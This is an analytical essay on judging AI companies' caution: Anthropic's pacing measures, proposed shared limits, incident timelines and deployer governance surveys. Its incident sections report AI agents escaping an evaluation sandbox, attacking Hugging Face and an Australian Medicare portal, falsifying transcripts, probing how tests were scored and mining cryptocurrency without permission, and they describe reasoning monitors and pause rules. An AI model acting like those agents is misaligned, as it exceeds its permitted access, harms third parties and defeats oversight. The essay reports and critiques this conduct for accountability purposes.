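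The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that the six-week delay will slow dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can spend those weeks improving their methods and the company's existing models, and the run that starts in January may benefit from what they learn.

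The two figures measure different things, so both could be right. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure a model that thieves would otherwise have stolen, the delay is valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. But Amodei's comparison with the race makes the delay sound like a bigger sacrifice than it probably is.

Anthropic is also reassigning staff, which may matter more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If they stay in their new jobs, those teams will be without them long after January.

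A commenter called Archimedes, responding to StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked how anyone could tell the pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. A developer that has just finished pretraining one model might need its computers for the later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible but depends on employees being able to speak up safely.

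An outsider with the right access could check more directly by looking for a dated plan to start in November and comparing it with how Anthropic used its computers in the following weeks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how the company divides its computing power, and promises outside evaluators roughly the same access as its internal risk teams. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture among the evaluators that Anthropic has embedded.

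These evaluators can't force the company to do anything. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, makes this point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), objecting to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. Bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator at Anthropic can reveal a broken promise, if the company doesn't redact the evidence, but can't penalize the company.

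#### Paused releases and limited internal use

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. This probably costs more in the short term than the training delay does, since Anthropic is holding back products it could otherwise sell. The pause has no fixed end date, which is appropriate if the classifiers determine when it ends. But unless outsiders know what standard the classifiers have to meet, Anthropic could lower it when a competitor releases something better.

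Amodei disclosed a third, less noticed kind of delay, in which Anthropic limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Outsiders would not have noticed if the company had skipped this step, so publicity is a less likely motive. The delay also means more of the testing happens before wide internal use.

#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's last measure is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

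The AI Futures Project predicts that if companies kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because both estimates come from the same model, their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

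A 14-day wait can cause a longer delay because it applies to one model after another. The mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six waits would total 84 days, but the delay would be shorter in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

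In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". The 37 days are about a tenth of a year, and even the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait are about a third of one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the offer amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver should stop. Lifland is more positive, calling the wait "non-negligible" and seeing some value in practicing the technique.

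The better argument for a 14-day trial is the practice it would provide. The trial would show whether a company can keep its newest model out of capability research while still using it for safety work, and whether anyone can check the boundary between the two. A 90-day wait can't work until someone solves both problems.

### Military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that a developer will give up business to keep a limit. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This refusal is easier to verify than an internal delay because the Pentagon could have contradicted Anthropic's account.

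The refusal came as AI companies were loosening their rules on military use. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defense partnerships, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. So Anthropic was defending two limits that remained after it had given up a wider ban. A company can reasonably change its mind about defense work, and some people think democracies need the best AI for their armed forces. But a reader who knew only about the lost contract would think Anthropic's policy on military use had become stricter, when overall it had become looser.

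A developer also has trouble knowing whether a customer respects its limits. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike in the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

That answer suggests checking two things in any military policy. The first is whether the developer can find out what the customer did, through usage records or a right to investigate. The second is how much thought the human decision requires. Someone who approves a target after looking at an AI's recommendation for a few seconds has technically made the final decision, but may have added very little judgment.

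### Proposals for shared limits

A shared limit would stop rivals from overtaking a developer that holds back, and several developers have said they want one. The Future of Life Institute examined the calls for a possible slowdown or pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive made in the first half of 2026. Every call depended on companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time under identical terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals didn't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

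In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower improvement in capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, Parekh reports, though two days earlier Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against slowing down. Agreeing with an essay commits a company to very little. OpenAI did something more useful in November, when it proposed something that companies could measure.

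Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested that each company adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross a limit until the company's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

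Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each word, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct words in a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39 ≈ 4. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a shared limit would set a minimum perplexity, and companies would have to meet the conditions before going below it.

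The measure has some advantages. It produces a single number, developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and they can apply it before a model has learned to act as an assistant.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

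The first and third drawbacks are related. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. It can make a model far more capable without changing the loss measured during pretraining. A company that had reached the limit could therefore leave its base model unchanged and use its extra computing power for reinforcement learning. The limit might then slow pretraining but speed up reinforcement learning.

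Companies would also have to agree on which text to test their models on, because perplexities from different texts are not comparable. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors. An independent body could run every company's models on a secret set of test documents, but the companies would have to trust it with access to unreleased models.

Loss can still be useful. Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using it alone, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. The bigger gap is that neither exchange of data commits a company to stop at a particular number. OpenAI and Anthropic have published information that rivals could use, an unusual concession that is a reason to take the discussion seriously. So far, though, neither has had to hold back a model as a result.

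Amodei would give the government power to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with this but agrees, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit is probably easier to define than adequate safeguards, though someone would still have to decide which computing counts as research.

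### Caution, timing or publicity

Publicity is one possible explanation for Anthropic's November announcement, since the company had good reasons to want a story about its caution. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the announcement, after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters that day. Nolan adds that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

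Commercial timing is another possible explanation for the delay. Karpf had noted in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI risk but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. A short training delay that left current products on sale was unlikely to upset customers, and the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading isn't enough to tell what it will cost.

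A company can be careful and still seek publicity for it, though. Amodei openly relies on reputation to influence other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. If this works, Anthropic has to publicize its restraint for other companies to adopt it. The same strategy would also reward a company for measures that sound like sacrifices but require little of it, so what a company gives up for each measure matters more than its motive.

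RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, offers a reason why sincere concern might still produce only short delays. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic wins the race, but only 60% if a less careful rival does. Leaving the race would then double the chance of disaster, from 20% to 40%. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right. But every developer can believe it is the careful one, and the comparison leaves out the possibility that stopping would persuade others to stop.

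In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways that are hard to see. That seems about right for the November measures. The transfer of staff and the limits on internal use look like real caution, because they require a sacrifice or would have been easy to skip. The release pause probably does too. The training delay is harder to count as a sacrifice, and the 14-day wait is still an experiment.

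OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also looks cautious, but it served the company's commercial interests too. OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face break-in, and California's attorney general was investigating. Releasing a model that had deceived OpenAI's own researchers could have hurt its business more than shelving the model did. A harder test will come when a model falls slightly short on safety, customers badly want it and no regulator is watching.

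Anthropic could make its next test easier to judge by publishing, before January, the standard of security and alignment it must reach before pretraining starts, and asking one of its embedded evaluators to confirm whether it has. If the company then missed the standard and waited longer, outsiders would know the reason for the delay, could measure its length, and would have independent confirmation that the standard had not been met.

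## Judging how companies respond after something goes wrong

Even careful companies have some failures. A company's response to a failure is often easier to judge than its precautions, because outsiders can compare its account with records it doesn't control, kept by victims, reporters and courts.

### Building a timeline

A timeline needs five dates: when the harm began, when the company detected it, when it told the people affected, when it told the public, and when it fixed the problem.

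A long gap between an incident and its detection suggests poor monitoring. A long delay between detecting it and notifying the people affected is worse, because the company knew about the danger while they had no chance to protect themselves. Some delay before telling the public is easier to defend, since announcing a weakness before fixing it can help other attackers.

A useful sixth date is when someone in the company first received a warning. Companies tend to count from when they understood what was happening, which leaves out the earlier period when they could have done so.

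California's SB 53 offers a rough standard for how quickly companies should report incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the law may not cover many of the cases below, but 15 days is still a reasonable standard for them.

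Once the dates are established, the next questions are whether anyone outside the company investigated, how much they could see, and whether the company changed a rule or only repaired the particular fault. It also helps to know whether a lawsuit, regulatory action or a news report came before the change.

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an internal research model it never intended to release, could break into software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, without safeguards that it uses in its products for customers. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

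| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the message board, and they decided that the evaluation could continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and began repairs |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
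| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems started an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its full report and new rules |

OpenAI responded well once it made the connection on July 20, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. But by then nine days had passed since the break-in began, and about eight weeks since the first sighting in late May. The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in, which was enough time to prevent it.

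OpenAI's monitoring also never detected the attack on Hugging Face itself. The July 19 alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its own report that it found out through an internal alert, followed by an exchange of evidence with Hugging Face. The second account reflects slightly better on OpenAI's monitoring, but in both, Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack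 first.

#### Disclosure in stages

The announcement on July 21 left out a lot. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for a fuller account. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, was the first to give exact dates for the attack, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of July, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted the agents also got into accounts on four other services. In August, two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the origins of the breach went back to May.

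A company can disclose in stages without being evasive, because investigators learn more as they go, and waiting until they know everything would leave people uninformed for weeks. A better sign of candor is whether the company discloses each new fact itself. OpenAI disclosed most of them here, but not all. According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), outside researchers found in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI's August report had mentioned the use of exposed accounts in May, but described it as part of unrelated research.

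#### The warnings from staff

OpenAI presents the missed signals largely as a failure of communication. One team saw the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not understand its significance. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should" instead of "could", which is closer to admitting fault.

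The New York Times found evidence of another cause. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the Times report, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

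OpenAI later admitted to much the same gap. It already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the attack. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff concerns about the company's security practices began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

Both explanations may be true, but they need different remedies. Clearer rules for passing warnings upward would help if leaders hadn't heard about the problem, but would do little good if they had heard and put the release schedule first. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every security report seriously and has channels for raising concerns. That doesn't answer the point about the emails, since the employees did raise their concerns and the executives replied.

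#### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited outside researchers to its offices while its own investigation was still under way, which is unusual and to its credit. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days there and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave the team around 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and twice invited the team back to fill gaps.

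METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. If METR is right, hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the motive. METR also found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a concern for any safeguard that relies on transcripts.

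The investigation's main weakness was its scope. OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, and METR concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27 or whether the repairs would work. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, but to assist its lawyers as an expert, which is a less independent role.

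OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR said it had flagged any important redactions. METR worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It said this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A public body with a legal right to investigate serious incidents would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

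#### A patch and a changed process

OpenAI responded to its agents' behavior twice, and the two responses show the difference between a patch and a changed process. On July 5 and 6, its security team quickly and competently removed the credentials that the agents had misused, blocked the route they had taken and told the software's maker about the flaw. But the evaluations resumed on July 7 without the monitoring programs, and by the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet.

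A patch closes one hole, and a capable agent may find the next one. A changed process should also catch failures that nobody has thought of yet. The rules that OpenAI announced in August are mostly of this second kind:

- Programs must monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the attack, whenever it uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning.
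- A severe alert summons staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable change, because staff would need evidence that an evaluation was safe to continue. On June 27 they let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, so a severe problem should lead to a pause in about an hour, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

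OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it learned from the same incident. A fairer test would be a staged failure of a different kind, designed by people who don't work on the monitors.

Some of the plan was also unfinished. Under "Changes made" headings, OpenAI listed a company-wide tool for halting evaluations, which was still in development, and a protocol that "will" settle who can stop a run. An outsider should record whether each item is in force or only planned, and check again after six months. OpenAI did make some immediate sacrifices. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and in September it shelved a model for safety reasons.

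### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

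OpenAI notified the Australian government at least nine weeks after the Medicare breach, compared with nine days for Hugging Face. The difference may be because Hugging Face had detected its attacker and was already investigating, so it might well have identified OpenAI without help. The Australian government had apparently noticed nothing and depended on OpenAI to tell it. The Medicare case is therefore the better test of candor, and OpenAI did much worse on it.

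How much worse this is depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. After the July attack, it searched millions of records of past training and evaluation runs. If that search turned up the Medicare breach in September, the delay was mainly a monitoring failure, and OpenAI deserves some credit for searching. If OpenAI already knew in July, it waited two months to tell a government about a breach of that government's own health systems. Anyone with access to OpenAI's internal records could settle this by checking the date of discovery.

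### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued on November 16, 2026 (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

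These are allegations by a party that wants to win in court, but OpenAI's account supports some of them, including the missed signals and the lack of monitors. It is harder to settle whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI points out that its agents used flaws nobody knew about. The state can reply that the evaluation was supposed to measure the agents' ability to find unknown flaws.

The complaint also describes OpenAI as less open with a regulator than with METR. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have had legal reasons to be cautious, since the regulator, unlike METR, could seek penalties, but a company is not fully accountable if it shares evidence only with people who can't punish it.

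The August rules came almost three months before the lawsuit, so it can't have caused them. The investigation that came before the suit, the publicity, and OpenAI's own alarm at what had happened might have contributed.

### Harm to consumers

Consumer harms are harder to put on a timeline because they often build up over months, and the victims or their families may know about them long before the company admits anything. The technical cause is often simpler, though. In the cases below, people were using products that the companies had released, and no sandbox escape was involved.

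#### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. News reports spread in the first days of January 2026. On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14. X then said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers.

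The subscription rule was a poor response. It reduced the number of people who could make the images and made those people easier to trace, but subscribers could still make them. The later block addressed the harm itself, but came only after regulators had acted. Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January and again in late January, and found that it still sometimes produced sexualized images of people who had not consented. Outsiders can run similar tests for many consumer harms, and the results are much better evidence of a fix than a company's announcement.

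In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for current harms. Only one of the nine indicators in that category, added that year, covers how companies handle major incidents, so the grade doesn't reflect the Grok response alone.

#### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. On the day of the lawsuit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it released at the end of September. In January 2026 it began rolling out a system that estimates a user's age and applies stricter settings to anyone who seems to be under 18.

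OpenAI introduced all of these protections after the lawsuit and the news coverage, although it had added reminders to take breaks a few weeks before the lawsuit. The quick response may mean that OpenAI worked very fast, or that it could have released parental controls much sooner. Parental controls help only families who set them up, and a teenager in trouble may not have a parent who does. Age estimation is the more substantial change because it applies by default, though it will misjudge some users.

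The Raine case is one of a growing number of wrongful-death claims against leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company that has seen one such claim can't easily argue that it had no warning of the next.

#### Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, and many of its users were teenagers. It changed its rules for minors in three rounds:

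- In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide that February, sued the company. It announced new protections for minors at about the same time.
- In December 2024, days after two more families sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers.
- In October 2025, after further lawsuits and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by November 25.

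Each round of measures followed legal pressure. The early measures adjusted the product, while the last one removed the feature at the center of the lawsuits. That removal took effect about 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. The company deserves credit for giving up a feature that its younger users valued, but it could have restricted the feature while it tried milder measures.

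Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, which raised the question of what happens to safeguards when a company fails. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In December the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The new owner and the law will determine whether the ban on open-ended chats lasts.

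### Alibaba's unauthorized agent

Alibaba had an incident similar to OpenAI's but smaller. In a technical paper from the end of 2025, its researchers described an agent called ROME that, during training, opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked or permitted it to do either. When the company's firewall raised alerts, staff first suspected an ordinary security problem, then matched the times of the alerts to the agent's activity. They tightened the sandbox and added training meant to discourage such behavior.

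Alibaba published this without being forced to by a lawsuit, regulator or news report. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with being more transparent than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. That seems fair, with some reservations. The incident mainly affected Alibaba's own computers, so admitting it was easier than telling another company or a government about a break-in. The disclosure was also part of a long technical paper, and the press took about two months to notice it. Because Alibaba Cloud has no published safety framework, outsiders can't check whether the repairs became a lasting rule.

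### The cases compared

| Case | What came before the main change | What the company changed, and when | Patch or process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The victim's disclosure, news reports and a state investigation | Required monitoring and a 30-minute pause rule, August 2026 | A patch in July, then a process |
| OpenAI and Medicare | The Hugging Face attack | The same August rules, announced before Australia learned of the breach | Process, if the rules cover such cases |
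| xAI and Grok | News reports, then regulators | Subscribers only, then a block on some edits, January 2026 | Patches |
| OpenAI and Adam Raine | A lawsuit and news reports | Parental controls, September 2025, and age estimation from January 2026 | Process |
| Character.AI | Lawsuits, then a federal inquiry | Protections in 2024 and an end to open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Patches, then a changed product |
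| Alibaba and ROME | Its own firewall alerts | A tighter sandbox and new training, by the end of 2025 | Partly both |

In most of these cases, outside attention came before the main change. But the table overstates how often companies need it to act, because incidents that a company finds and fixes quietly rarely become public. Alibaba's case is known only because its researchers chose to write about it.

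### What a count of incidents can show

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times report on staff warnings, adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed agents that left test environments and attacked other systems. OpenAI had the most such incidents. It would be easy to conclude that OpenAI is the least careful of the four, but the number of published incidents depends on three things:

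published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share published

Suppose company A has 40 incidents in a year, detects 75% of them and publishes 80% of those it detects, which comes to 24. Company B has 100 incidents, detects 20% and publishes 20% of those, which comes to 4. Judged by published incidents, company A looks six times worse, although it had fewer than half as many incidents. The actual number also depends on how much a company uses its agents, so a large developer will tend to have more incidents than a small one that is equally careful.

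The dates of OpenAI's 19 cases suggest that better detection explains part of the count. Most of the incidents happened before the July attack, but OpenAI published them after it began searching its old records. The rise in published cases during the autumn is therefore not evidence that its agents were behaving worse then. The incidents were still real failures, and in many of them OpenAI's monitoring either missed the problem at the time or failed to prompt a response.

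The share of incidents OpenAI has published is harder to judge. California's complaint states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If those cases are similar to the 19, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of them by mid-October. But some of the 80 could be trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have, and a company might sensibly publish only the serious ones. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and without those details outsiders can't tell whether it left out only trivial cases or damaging ones too.

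A rising incident count is more worrying if the company's monitoring and use of agents have stayed the same, if outsiders keep finding the incidents first, or if the same kind of failure recurs after a supposed fix. A falling count is good news only if the company is monitoring at least as thoroughly as before. The counts would be far more useful if companies also published how many agent runs their monitors covered, how many serious incidents they found, and how many of those an outsider reported first. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable models, so it should be able to produce all three numbers.

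## Assessing companies that use AI rather than build it

Most companies that use AI never train a frontier model, so they have no safety framework or system card to check. Their failures are also less visible than a break-in. A bank's software, for example, may turn down good borrowers for years before anyone notices a pattern. There is less evidence about these companies than about AI developers, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

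### What care means for a deployer

Take an employer that buys software to screen job applicants. It can take care in six ways:

1. Keep a list of every AI tool in use, including AI features that suppliers have added to older software, and name a person responsible for each.
2. Ask the supplier what it tested, on what data, and whether it will report faults it finds later.
3. Test the tool on the employer's own applicants, since software that works for sales jobs may do badly for nurses.
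4. Have a person review decisions that hurt someone, such as rejections, with enough time and authority to overrule the software.
5. Monitor the results after launch, because both the model and the applicants can change.
6. Give applicants a way to complain, and keep a way of hiring without the tool in case it has to be switched off.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, gives similar examples, including a bank that compares a credit model's error rates across groups of customers before using the model. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard can help a company organize this work.

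Human review is probably the easiest of the six to do badly. A recruiter who has to check 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An assessor can usefully ask how often reviewers overrule the software. If they never do, either the software is nearly perfect or they are approving whatever it recommends. An employer can find out which by including some applications it knows the software wrongly rejected and counting how many the reviewers catch.

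### What companies report about themselves

The best recent figures come from a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports that about 500 organizations in many industries responded between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. The survey excluded China. Stanford HAI labels the survey's two waves 2024 and 2025.

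| What the survey asked | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the organization adopted no responsible-AI policies? | 24% | 11% |
| Does no department have main responsibility for AI governance? | 9% | 5% |
| How mature are its practices, from 1 to 4? (average) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Has it had an AI incident? | 8% | 8% |
| If so, was its response "excellent"? | 28% | 18% |

More companies have policies than a year earlier, and the increase is too large to be random error in a sample of this size. Some of it could still be because different companies answered.

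The last row is much weaker evidence. Only about 40 of the 500 organizations (8%) reported an incident, so the 18% of those that called their response excellent were about seven organizations.

#### Why the figures are probably too high

A company with nobody in charge of AI risk is unlikely to have had anyone suitable to answer the survey, so the sample probably leans toward companies that already take some care. Many respondents were also describing work they are responsible for.

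The 11% also depends on how the question was worded. It was about the effects of a company's responsible AI (RAI) policies, and one of the possible answers was "have not implemented RAI policies". A company with a one-page memo that nobody reads could truthfully pick a different answer.

The answers on incidents are also a reason for caution. A quarter of respondents credited their policies with reducing the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. But the share of companies with any incident didn't fall, and nearly nine in ten reported none in either year, so it is hard to see how a quarter could have measured a decrease. Some may have meant that their policies prevented incidents that would otherwise have happened, which is possible but difficult for them to know.

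#### The gap between policy and practice

Even by their own account, many companies have a policy but lack the practices to carry it out. Up to 89% have adopted a policy, but McKinsey found that only about 30% reached level 3 or higher on governance, where level 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place.

There is a similar gap between the risks companies recognize and those they are working to reduce:

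| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively reduce it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Unintended actions by an AI system | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Decisions nobody can explain | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Unfair treatment of groups | 30% | 22% | 8 |

Companies do best on inaccuracy, perhaps because wrong answers annoy their own staff and customers. The widest gap is for unintended actions, which is a serious weakness now that companies are giving agents more freedom to act. The share working to reduce fairness risks fell from 29% to 22%, even though people rejected by a biased tool may never learn that it was biased.

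McKinsey reports that technology, media and telecommunications companies and financial firms have the most mature practices, but it gives no scores for them in its text. The first group may include companies that build AI, so its lead is weaker evidence about deployers. Organizations with a dedicated AI governance role or an internal audit team in charge averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those with nobody clearly responsible. Appointing someone may improve a company's practices, but companies that take AI risk seriously are also more likely to appoint someone.

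Spending is the only thing the survey compares by company size. Among companies with at least $30 billion in yearly revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most companies below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. This doesn't make the large companies more careful, since a bigger budget can be a smaller share of revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue that spends $1 million is spending 0.2% of it, while one with $30 billion that spends $50 million is spending about 0.17%. Small companies may still be worse off, because some costs, such as hiring a specialist, don't shrink with the company.

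### Checking employers directly in New York City

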